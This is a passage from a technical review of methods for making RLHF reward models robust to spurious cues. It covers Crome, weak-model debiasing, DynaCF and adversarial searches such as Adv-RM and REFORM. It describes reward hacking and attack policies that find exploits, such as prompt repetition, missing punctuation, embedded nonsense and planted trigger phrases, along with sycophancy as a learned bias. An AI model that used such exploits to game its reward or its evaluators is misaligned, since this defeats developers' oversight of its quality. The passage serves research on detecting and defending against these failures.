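The rewrites alone produced essentially all of the gain on safety and reasoning. Adding ties under an unrelated question helped a great deal on difficult chat but slightly lowered the result on reWordBench. The paper states that every kind of tie improved on rewrites alone, but its RewardBench averages show this only for ties under an unrelated question, either by themselves or combined with ties between answers of matched quality. Crome's success is therefore stronger evidence for describing quality than for teaching a model to ignore unknown features.

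The developers also tested best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 compared the responses that Crome and RRM picked for 2,985 prompts. When N was 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28.0% of cases and RRM's in 14.1%, with ties in the rest. When N was 32, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. Crome's choices were also more often correct on grade-school maths.

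On harmful prompts, choosing among N responses with Crome led to fewer successful attacks than choosing with the ordinary reward model. At N = 2, the attack success rate was 32.2% with Crome and 32.8% with the ordinary model. At N = 32, the rates were 39.4% and 42.1%. Choosing from more responses made the results less safe with either model, but the attack success rate rose less with Crome.

### Separating features without a description

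Yang and colleagues' CausalRM splits a reward model's internal representation into "causal" and "non-causal" parts, without using descriptions or irrelevant answers. A decoder must rebuild the original representation from both parts, which discourages the network from discarding information.

On unfamiliar datasets, CausalRM was 62.3% accurate for dialogue and 85.6% for maths, compared with 59.7% and 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. A policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of familiar kinds of maths problem, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary model and 72.5% for one trained with the best alternative. A policy trained with InfoRM, which compresses the representation but doesn't split it, solved only 48.0% because it learned to exploit the score.

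Yang and colleagues also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. When they added it to test responses regardless of quality, the ordinary model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than that of an ordinary model trained and tested on clean data. For CausalRM, the drop was 1.7 points, which is surprisingly small. If the phrase was added independently to each response, it marked the chosen one in 94% of the training pairs where only one response had it. The training objective favors keeping such a reliable cue in the causal part, and it is unclear why CausalRM relied on it so little. The result shows that the method can resist a planted cue, but a developer could not count on the same outcome with another bias.

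### What the list leaves out

Crome still depends on a list, but of good qualities instead of biases. If the oracle leaves out something that matters, such as tone in a letter of condolence, no rewrite will teach the reward model to value it. The model can still learn about tone from the original preference pairs, but it can also learn their biases. The tie pairs teach the model to ignore every difference between irrelevant answers, including differences that matter whatever the question, such as whether an answer is polite or insulting.

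Listing a spurious feature as a quality may be worse, because the rewrites then train the bias into the reward model. The oracle reasonably listed format for the question on global warming, since the user had asked for a table. But Crome's developers used formatting as an example of a spurious attribute in one of their own experiments. The published version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* acknowledges the oracle's role by describing the attributes as those that are "(or the oracle deems to be)" causally relevant.

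In that experiment, the developers replaced the oracle's lists with five fixed features: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. The resulting reward model did much worse on RewardBench. The oracle's lists are evidently better than an arbitrary one, but the experiment also confirms the objection's premise that a poor list does harm.

Crome also does more than copy the oracle's verdicts. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% on RewardBench when used directly as a judge, while the Crome model trained with its help scored 87.9%. But the Crome model was also trained on UltraFeedback's preference labels, so its higher score doesn't mean that it recovered qualities missing from the lists.

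With a weaker oracle, Gemma 3 27B, Crome still beat RRM, but its lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.4 to 3.2 on reWordBench. At least half of the advantage therefore depended on the better oracle. A more direct test of the objection would remove a real quality from the lists and measure whether the reward model stopped rewarding it, but none of these experiments did that.

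Even if the list is perfect, a rewrite rarely changes just one thing. To make the chosen answer on global warming less clear, the oracle deleted the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat and an example about cleared forests. The clearer version is therefore also longer and more complete. The automatic check passed this rewrite, so the training pair rewards length along with clarity. In pairs for conciseness, the longer version loses, but the two effects won't necessarily cancel out.

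The first version of the paper includes a theorem that avoids this problem by assumption. It bounds the error in the learned weights, given k quality attributes, ℓ spurious ones and m rewritten pairs. The number of spurious attributes enters the bound only through √(log(k + ℓ)/m), so even a very large number would raise the bound only slightly. But the proof assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one. If the rewrites never alter length, for example, length can't explain why one version wins. This argument no longer applies when clarity and length change together.

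The developers acknowledge that rewrites can alter spurious features, and they use the tie pairs to address this. Crome can place the clearer and less clear versions under an unrelated question and label them a tie, which counteracts a general preference for the longer version. This seems to help. On 761 RewardBench pairs where the correct answer was at least 100 word-pieces shorter, Crome was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the ordinary model.

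The effect on a policy was much smaller. When the developers trained policies on pairs ranked by each reward model, the average response length was 3,445 with Crome and 3,572 with the ordinary model, a difference of less than 4%. With ODIN, which was designed in advance to address length bias, the average was 1,866. Crome's policy still had the highest length-corrected win rate, 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary model and 41.5% for ODIN, so its responses improved even though they remained long.

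## Using a weak model to stand in for unknown shortcuts

Crome needs a capable model to describe a good answer. Another approach needs only the preference data and a weak model. It assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than quality. If so, the pairs that the weak model predicts correctly and confidently are those that can be solved with a shortcut. Developers can then train the main reward model mostly on the other pairs, without identifying the shortcut.

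### Origins in text and image classification

The approach comes from work on classifiers in 2020 and 2021. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, studied MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave 30% of the training examples an added number that usually revealed the answer. Early in training, the model got nearly every test example right when the number matched the correct answer and nearly every one wrong when it didn't.

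In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a language model with 4 million parameters on the unaltered dataset and sorted 1,000 of its most confident mistakes. The model had predicted a contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always when the second sentence contained a negation such as "not". In 51%, it had predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, mostly when the two shared many words. Researchers had already found both shortcuts by hand, but the weak model learned them without anyone specifying them in advance.

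Some correlations in training data do no harm. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained networks on images in which each digit nearly always appeared in its own colour. Networks trained to name the digit relied on colour, and their accuracy was 50.3% when tested without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for networks also trained without it. Networks trained to name the colour still scored 99.97%. They conclude that a bias does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended feature.

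### Applying the method to preference pairs

Developers first train the weak model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For each pair, they then calculate d_w, the model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The weak model's probability for the recorded label is p = σ(d_w). Utama and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for examples that the weak model had not trained on, since it may have memorised the others.

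If d is the main reward model's score difference for the same pair, developers can use p to reweight the pair, or add the two models' score differences, which is called a product of experts:

reweighted loss = −(1 − p) ln σ(d)

product-of-experts loss = −ln σ(d + d_w)

In both cases the weak model stays fixed while the main model trains, and only the main model scores responses afterwards.

A pair with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with p = 0.1 gets 0.9. The product of experts starts with the same nine-to-one ratio, because when the main model's score difference d is zero, the size of the gradient with respect to d is 1 − σ(d_w), which is also 0.1 or 0.9. The methods diverge as the main model learns. Once d reaches 2 on the pair with p = 0.1, which the weak model gets wrong, the gradient shrinks to 0.11 under the reweighted loss but is still 0.55 under the product of experts, because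 the main model has to outweigh the weak model's mistake.

This approach has several variants. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) stops training an ordinary model early, then trains a second model, repeating each example the first got wrong several times. *Learning from Failure* (LfF) trains the weak and main models together and weights each example by the weak model's share of their combined loss. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) builds the weak model from the main model's own shallow representations.

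All of these methods need counterexamples. In the earlier example where the better answer was always both correct and longer, a weak model could fit every pair with length alone and reach the ideal score difference of 2. In a product of experts, the main model would then have nothing left to learn and would ignore correctness as well as length. Sanh and colleagues saw a similar effect with a planted cue. Their method resisted it better than ordinary training did, but its accuracy also fell as the cue became almost perfectly reliable.

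### How weak the model should be

Utama and colleagues gave their weak model the same architecture as the main model but trained it on less data. They used 2,000 examples and three passes for MNLI, and 500 examples and four passes for the easier task of spotting duplicate questions. They chose these settings so that the weak model was right on about 60 to 70% of unseen training examples and gave more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9.

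Sanh and colleagues varied the weak model's size instead. With a 4-million-parameter weak model, the main model's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4%, but on a separate test, its accuracy on sentence pairs where word overlap was misleading rose from 26.7% to 56.4%. With a 41-million-parameter weak model, the main model learned to do the opposite of the shortcut. Its accuracy was 97% on the misleading pairs but 3% on pairs where overlap gave the right answer. On MNLI, it scored 28%, while guessing would get about 33%.

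The stopping point matters just as much, and choosing it can again require a list of known shortcuts. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tested JTT on photographs of birds, where waterbirds usually appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Ordinary training was 72.6% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, and JTT raised this to 86.7%. But they had chosen JTT's settings using a validation set with labeled backgrounds. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's accuracy on the worst combination was 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

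Utama and colleagues did not use the challenge tests to choose their settings, so their results are better evidence that the approach can work on an unnamed bias. On the word-overlap test, reweighting with their weak model improved accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for reweighting designed for that bias. They also tested a second method, which uses the weak model's probabilities to make the main model less confident on likely shortcut examples. Models trained this way improved on all four other datasets tested, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, while the version aimed at word overlap got worse on two.

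### Why mislabelled pairs gain weight

A weak model disagrees with the recorded label when a pair is a true counterexample to the shortcut, but also when somebody has labelled the pair wrongly. Suppose that a shortcut gives the right label on 80 of 100 pairs, that 12 pairs are true counterexamples and that 8 are mislabelled. The weak model puts a probability of 0.9 on the recorded label for the 80 pairs and 0.1 for the rest:

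| Kind of pair | Number | Weight of each (1 − p) | Total weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut gives the right label | 80 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 30.8% |
| True counterexample | 12 | 0.9 | 10.8 | 41.5% |
| Mislabelled | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 27.7% |

Reweighting raises the share of mislabelled pairs from 8% to about 28%. It upweights the true counterexamples just as much, which is the purpose of the method, but two in five of the pairs it emphasises are mislabelled.

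The weights also overcorrect. The shortcut now agrees with the label in only 31% of the weighted data, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalising the feature. If the weak model had given the 80 pairs a probability of 0.8, matching how often the shortcut is right, and the others 0.2, the two groups would have had equal weight. The shortcut would then not have helped predict the label, and the mislabelled share would have been 20%. Overconfidence therefore increases both the overcorrection and the mislabelled share, although Utama and colleagues deliberately trained their weak models to be confident to separate the examples more clearly.

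Utama and colleagues also gradually weaken the adjustment during training. For preference pairs, this means multiplying d_w by a number that falls from 1 to 0.8. In the example, the weak model's 0.9 would end up at about 0.85 and the mislabelled share at 24%.

Some ways of training the weak model are especially likely to single out mislabelled pairs. LfF uses generalized cross-entropy, a loss that multiplies the usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled answer and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q at 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so training concentrates on examples the model already fits well. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) explains that this loss was originally a way to handle wrong labels, because it fits clean examples first and noisy ones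 late. The examples the weak model fails to learn will therefore include many of the wrong labels.

The damage depends on why annotators make mistakes. In the example, every wrong label contradicts the shortcut, as a misclick might. If an annotator instead picks a worse response because it is longer, the wrong label matches the shortcut, and reweighting reduces the label's influence. Developers could also have a judge check the pairs that the weak model confidently gets wrong before giving them more weight. In the example, the judge would check 20 pairs instead of 100.

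### Tests on reward models

Little published work tests this approach on reward models. The most direct example, by Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) in *Loose lips sink ships*, targeted length bias. They trained a main reward model with 7 billion parameters and a "bias-only" one with 560 million in a product of experts. Unlike Sanh and colleagues, they trained both models at the same time. They gave the smaller model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the text.

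With one of Shen and colleagues' starting models, the policy's average response length fell from 689 with an ordinary reward model to 586 with the new one. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the new reward model, which won 57.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues did not report whether any bias other than length had changed.

It is also doubtful that the smaller model learned only a bias. Shen and colleagues compared versions of the two models at four sizes, and the bias-only model's accuracy was always within one percentage point of the main model's. At 7.1 billion parameters, the figures were 66.7% and 67.5%. According to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the longer response wins 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, so a model that knew only length would probably have scored lower. The bias-only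 model had presumably learned some of what makes a response good, and a product of experts discourages the main model from learning it too.

These figures also show that Utama and colleagues' rule does not transfer easily to reward models. An ordinary reward model in the same experiments was 66.9% accurate, within the 60 to 70% range that is supposed to identify a weak model. Preference labels are so hard to predict that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model has learned only shortcuts.

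Later work has mostly either stopped using separate weak models or used them for a bias named in advance. For example, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) trains a small model to learn how reward varies with length, then uses it to remove that relationship from the reward model.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, test the main reward model for shortcuts while it is being trained. Before training, simple rules produce several edited versions of each chosen response, for example without its Markdown formatting. During training, the current reward model scores the original pair and the edited versions. If m is its score difference for the original pair and m_k is the difference after edit k, then:

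sensitivity s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × share of edits with m_k below zero

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The setting μ controls how heavily to count cases where the rejected response outscores an edited version of the chosen one. Suppose the original score difference is 1.5 and two edits reduce it to 1.3 and 1.1. The average change is 0.3, neither edit puts the rejected response ahead, and the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the edits changed the difference by an average of 0.9 or more, the weight would fall to its minimum of 0.1. The weight multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

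Unlike the weak-model methods, DynaCF usually gives less weight to pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, because m is below zero for these pairs and m_k usually is too. This would reduce the influence of mislabelled pairs, but also of true counterexamples that the model has not yet learned.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and tested on RM-Bench, which has short, long and Markdown-formatted versions of right and wrong responses. In its Easy split the right response has the richer style, and in its Hard split the wrong one does. *Patterning in Practice* uses the same benchmark to test another way of reweighting pairs:

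| Method and base model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 69.0 → 73.1 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 72.2 → 74.2 |
| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 |

DynaCF improved the Hard results with almost no loss on Easy, and training took about 12% more computation. However, it had to keep recalculating the weights. With weights calculated once before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.5% on Hard, worse than with no reweighting. In contrast, updating JTT's list of mistakes every ten passes lowered its worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 86.7% to 77.1%. The updates came from the main model's mistakes, which may no longer reflect the shortcut once that model has begun to correct it.

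DynaCF's edits come from a fixed list. For chat and safety prompts, the rules change formatting, length, verbosity and tone. Maths and code have their own rules, such as removing greetings before a solution or obvious comments from a program. RM-Bench's style changes are length and Markdown, both on the list, so the improvement on Hard is not evidence about unnamed biases.

Patterning also depends on somebody naming the bias, this time through a benchmark. Wang, Donoway and Murfet sampled slightly different versions of a trained reward model and measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the losses on RM-Bench's splits. They used these relations to choose weights for the pairs that should make the model better on Hard and worse on Easy, and it gained about 14 points on Hard and lost about 14 on Easy. The weights they calculated with the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced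 the bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. This is encouraging for weak-model methods, which also rely on weights calculated with one model being useful for training another.

### Whether shortcuts are easier to learn than quality

Some evidence supports the central assumption. *Position* (2026) reviews research showing that networks learn simple statistics first, such as differences between averages, and more complex relations only later. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. As data and model size grew, the models became more neutral about style and better at spotting deliberate errors and well-written but irrelevant answers. The larger models also improved on more of the tests with objectively correct answers, such as maths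 and coding, than the smaller ones did.

A weak model can be as simple as a logistic regression. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied preference pairs that set one language model's responses against another's. Length was a trivial shortcut in these pairs, and a logistic regression could easily separate the two models' responses to maths problems using style features such as bold text and hash marks. Developers can read such a regression's weights directly, but it can only find shortcuts among the features they gave it.

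Some signs of genuine quality can also be easy to learn. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) added four simple measures to a reward model: length, refusal, toxicity, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. Toxicity and similarity were the most informative. A weak model could therefore learn that people reject insults and irrelevant answers, and reweighting would then reduce the influence of the pairs that show this. In a product of experts, the main model could learn to penalise insults too little because the weak model, which developers discard after training, already penalises them.

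Sanh and colleagues may have seen this happen in a question-answering task. Their product of experts lowered the main model's score on ordinary questions from 88.7 to 83.1 and barely changed both its scores on questions with misleading sentences added. They suggest that the weak model had learned useful information that should not have been removed entirely. Adding some of the ordinary loss back raised the score on ordinary questions to 86.5 and improved both scores on the misleading questions by 2 to 3 points over ordinary training.

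Some biases may also be too hard for a weak model to learn. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preferences. A weak model could learn to favour a phrase like "you are right", but detecting subtler flattery requires working out what the user believes and whether the response endorses it. Shen and colleagues' noise would make this even harder. If the weak model gives a pair containing subtle flattery a probability of 0.5, d_w is zero and the product-of-experts loss equals the ordinary one, so it does nothing to stop the main model from learning the sycophancy.

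Rare biases are a problem even when they are simple. *Position* suggests that networks may favour patterns for being frequent rather than simple, though frequent patterns are often simple too. The word "goblin" is easy to detect, but if it appeared in one preference pair in a thousand, only about two of a weak model's 2,000 training pairs would contain it.

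## Searching for responses that the reward model scores wrongly

To find biases that a weak model would miss, developers can generate new responses and look for those the reward model scores wrongly. This search can produce far more responses than people could read, so developers need an automatic substitute for the judge.

Adv-RM and REFORM differ in how they judge whether the reward model has scored a response wrongly. Adv-RM also scores the response with a second reward model and treats it as bad if the two scores differ greatly. REFORM assumes the response is good if the policy that wrote it was trained to give good answers. Both methods turn the responses they find into preference pairs and train a new reward model on them.

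### Training a policy to make two reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology developed Adv-RM, described in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They use reinforcement learning to train an attack policy to write responses that the target reward model scores high and a comparison model scores low. They rescale both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to make them comparable.

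The simplest objective would be the gap between the two scores, but a large gap doesn't always mean that a response is bad. If the target gives one response 4 and the comparison model gives it 1, both models consider it better than average. Another response with scores of 1 and −2 has the same gap, but the comparison model considers it poor. Bukharin and colleagues therefore give the comparison model's score much more weight:

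attack reward = R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T

attack reward = R₁ − 25 otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the comparison model's. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12, whichever worked best. The threshold T is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. With λ at 10, the response with scores of 4 and 1 gets −6, and the one with scores of 1 and −2 gets 21.

The threshold stops the attack policy from earning a high reward for text that both models score poorly. Without it, a response that scores −3 on the target and −4 on the comparison model would earn 37, even though the target has not overrated it. With the threshold, it earns −28. (The paper lists the constant as −25, which would turn the penalty in the formula into a bonus, but the text says that the second case should always earn less.) Because λ is so large, the attack policy in effect searches for the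 responses that the comparison model scores lowest among those that the target scores above average.

Many responses written during this training are failed attacks, so Bukharin and colleagues filter them. They keep a response only if the target scores it above T and its value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. If those values were normally distributed, about 2.5% of the starting policy's responses would pass the second test.

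Each remaining attack becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The chosen response is an ordinary one from the starting policy, with an above-average score from the target so that it is unlikely to be poor. Nobody reads either response, so the label depends entirely on the assumption that a response the comparison model scores so low is worse.

Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulation where they could measure quality exactly. They relabeled a public preference dataset using one large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as a stand-in for human values. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on those labels, changing only the order of the data. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and the large model's score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among attack responses, where disagreement was much greater.

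Strong disagreement between the reward models was therefore a good sign of a bad response, but mild disagreement was almost uninformative. This is also a reason to doubt a common use of reward model ensembles, in which developers subtract the models' disagreement from the reward while training an ordinary policy. Most responses at that stage are ordinary, so the penalty may mainly add noise.

### How often the attacks succeed

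An attack succeeds if the target scores it above an ordinary response but the judge prefers the ordinary one. For the simulation, Bukharin and colleagues added a stricter test that requires the target's score to be above average and the large model's score to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On 128 held-out prompts, Adv-RM passed both tests every time.

Ordinary reward hacking was much less effective at finding faults than Adv-RM. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Its responses passed the ordinary test on 7.6% of prompts and the strict test on 1.3%. Many of its responses were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, passed the ordinary test on 18.8% of prompts but never passed the strict one, even with at least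 50 attempts per prompt, compared with four for Adv-RM.

The method depends on the parts that separate bad responses from merely disputed ones. On the training prompts, the full method passed the strict test 92.9% of the time. Removing the filter reduced this to 73.3%, removing the unequal weights reduced it to 16.4%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four annotators compared 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models also judged the attacks, and their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the response order was reversed.

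| Target | Comparison model | Success, human annotators | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-Nemotron 70B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA in-house model | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-Nemotron 70B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

According to the annotators, TextFooler and ordinary over-optimisation succeeded only 13 to 24% of the time. With about 50 pairs per method, the 83% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, far too small to explain the gap between it and the 24% from Llama 405B.

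Bukharin and colleagues suggest that attacks that fool the reward model may also fool a language model acting as judge. This is plausible for the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, which included nonsense that is easy to overlook in the middle of long, otherwise normal text. The rule about reversing the order may also have lowered the figure, since an inconsistent verdict counts as a failed attack, though DeepSeek-R1 judged under the same rule. A developer who used only Llama 405B would have concluded that three quarters of the attacks on this reward model had failed.

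The other two models had different weaknesses. Skywork gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and Nemotron 340B did the same for responses without punctuation. These exploits would be hard to predict from the usual list of known biases, such as length, flattery and formatting. Leaving out punctuation is nearly the opposite of the polished style that reward models are known to favour.

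Exploits found on one model mostly failed on the others. Bukharin and colleagues report some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Exploits of Nemotron 340B failed on Llama-Nemotron partly because Llama-Nemotron was the comparison model in those attacks, so the attack policy had learned to write responses that it scored low. The lack of transfer from Llama-Nemotron to Nemotron 340B is better evidence that the two models have different faults, because Nemotron 340B was not used in that search.

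### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of the new pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then train another attack policy against the new model, add its successful attacks to the data and retrain. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeds, so they stop, though this may only mean that this search method could find no more exploits.

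In the simulation, policies did best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 added pairs, and adding more made the results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar to each other, so the reward model overfits to them. Reinforcement learning tends to produce similar attacks, because a policy that has found one exploit gets more reward by repeating it than by looking for another. Ten thousand responses without punctuation would teach the reward model little more than the first few hundred would.

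To test the retrained models, Bukharin and colleagues used them to train new policies. In the simulation, Adv-RM only slightly raised the best quality that a policy reached. Its main benefit was that quality no longer fell as training continued. On real preference data, policies trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. RRM, which adds randomly chosen responses from other prompts, also performed well but was less stable.

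Most of these results depend on automatic judges. The judges for the real data were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the Llama-Nemotron reward model. The Llama-Nemotron model also defined quality in the simulation, yet Bukharin and colleagues had themselves shown that it could give high scores to responses with nonsense in the middle. A policy that learned to write such responses would have appeared to improve according to that judge.

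Ordinary accuracy, measured by the RewardBench average, rose slightly from 83.3% to 84.0%. Difficult chat improved from 61.2% to 64.0% and reasoning from 89.4% to 90.7%, while easy chat fell by about a point and safety barely changed. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to keep, so these scores are probably somewhat too high for both models.

Making the reward model more robust tripled the compute needed for training. Ordinary training took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of the search uses as much again, with 192 for training an attack policy and 32 for retraining the reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU-hours. A developer would have to repeat the search for each new reward model because the exploits transfer so poorly.

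### Steering generation with the reward model itself

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), avoids training an attack policy by reinforcement learning. Adv-RM looks only for bad responses with high scores, while REFORM also looks for good responses with low scores.

The search begins with a preference pair from the training data. A new version of the chosen response counts as a failure if it is still good but scores below the original rejected response. A new version of the rejected response counts as a failure if it is still bad but scores above the original chosen one. To help ensure that the new versions are good or bad as intended, REFORM generates the good ones with a policy trained on the preference data and the bad ones with a policy trained on the same data with all the labels reversed.

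A language model writes one token, or word-piece, at a time. At each step, REFORM takes the five tokens that the policy considers most likely, adds each in turn to the text so far and has the reward model score the five results. It then chooses a token by one of two rules:

good response with a low score: minimise r − α ln π

bad response with a high score: maximise r + α ln π⁻

Here r is the reward model's score for the text so far, π is the probability that the ordinary policy gives the token, π⁻ is the probability from the policy with reversed labels, and α controls how much fluency matters. (One version of the paper prints a plus sign in the first rule, which would favour unlikely tokens.)

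Suppose the ordinary policy is refusing a dangerous request and has written "It's". It gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.6 and "DANGEROUS" a probability of 0.2, and the reward model scores the two continuations 1.0 and −0.5. REFORM chooses the word with the lower value. With α at 1, the values are 1.51 for the lower-case word and 1.11 for the capitals, so it chooses the capitals. With α at 2, they are 2.02 and 2.72, so it chooses the ordinary spelling. Repeating this choice at every step produces a refusal with the same meaning but with whatever features the reward model scores low.

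As an approximation, REFORM scores unfinished responses with reward models that learned to score complete ones. Calculating the expected score across all possible endings would take far too long, and earlier work had found that the score of the unfinished text was a usable substitute. Pathmanathan and Huang's published code samples from the five tokens, giving better ones a higher probability, instead of always taking the best.

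REFORM's results look quite different from Adv-RM's. In one example, somebody asks what to put in a person's shampoo bottle as a prank. The dataset's chosen response suggests glitter, and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter. REFORM produced a long, garbled refusal warning that the idea would "only lead back down a bad rabbbiath". The reward model scored this refusal −3.6, compared with 0.7 for the rejected response. In another example, a misspelt answer about stealing personal data scored 6.0, compared with 3.4 for the dataset's chosen response.

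Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random changes to the text and with a language model that rewrote responses according to a list of attributes, such as clarity and verbosity. Both alternatives could find bad responses with high scores but largely failed to find good ones with low scores, which REFORM found more reliably. REFORM was less successful at finding bad responses with high scores. It found more of them when it considered ten or more tokens at each step instead of five, but the text became less readable, so the researchers kept the limit at five. REFORM also found a weakness involving several languages in Qwen 2.5 14B, but not in Mistral 7B, although nobody had included languages in a list of attributes to test.

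### Which pairs REFORM corrects

REFORM generates new versions for only the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest Bradley-Terry loss. The weak-model methods do the opposite and give more weight to pairs that a model gets wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang choose low-loss pairs because their earlier research found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns.

A low loss also makes the test for failure more demanding. If the chosen response scores 4 and the rejected one −1, the loss is only 0.007, and a new version of the chosen response counts as a failure only if its score drops by more than five points, to below −1. If it scores −2, the loss on the new pair is 1.31, nearly 200 times the loss on the original. Training on the new pair therefore produces a strong correction, while the original pair would barely change the reward model.

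REFORM pairs each new good version with the original rejected response and each new bad version with the original chosen one. Pathmanathan and Huang then train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. They use two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (HH) and PKU BeaverTails. The HH training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while RRM's version has 340,296. Two new pairs for every selected one would produce this 10% increase, so the figure may not account for versions that failed the filter.

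Retraining from scratch was necessary. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the BeaverTails model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to chance. Adding a penalty to keep the model's internal representation near the original raised accuracy only to 52.3%. The new pairs contain so much odd text that a model trained on them alone seems to lose its ability to judge ordinary responses.

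### How robust the REFORM models are

To test the retrained models, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model alter responses in four ways, by adding unnecessary words and by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. They measured how far each change reduced the share of pairs in which the chosen response scored higher. On average, REFORM's models were 35 to 45% more robust than ordinary ones across the two datasets and two sizes of reward model. They were also more robust than models trained with RRM.

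Capitalisation was the exception, where the result became slightly worse. This is surprising because one of the search's published examples contains erratic capitals. In that example, the reward model scored a refusal to help with a cyberattack below an answer that explained how to carry one out. Evidently, finding an exploit and adding it to the training data does not guarantee that the reward model will handle similar cases better.

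Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each test used 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, and either could be due to chance.

The robustness test has a more serious limitation. It alters only the chosen response, so it measures whether a good response keeps its advantage after becoming wordy or misspelled. Reward hacking depends on the opposite error, in which a bad response gets a high score. A reward model that gave a bonus for misspellings would do very well on this test and would be easy to exploit.

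Some of REFORM's training pairs do teach the reward model to score garbled text higher, because each garbled but harmless response wins its pair. The garbled harmful responses lose theirs and should counteract this, but REFORM finds fewer of them. In a published example with repeated words, the retrained model seems to have given the padded text 8.75 and the clean original 3.39, though an apparently mislabelled column makes this uncertain. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that policies are unlikely to learn to write such text as long as training keeps them close to a starting policy that doesn't write that way. The protection then comes from the KL penalty or a similar limit, and would weaken if developers optimised harder.

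Pathmanathan and Huang found no such problem in the policies they trained. They used the retrained reward models to select the best of 16 responses and to train policies with two standard algorithms. Google's Gemini rated the resulting responses as slightly less harmful than those from the original reward models, and their readability was about the same. Some measures of diversity fell slightly. These findings are more relevant to reward hacking than the robustness test is, but they cover only fairly mild optimisation.

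### Errors that both reward models share

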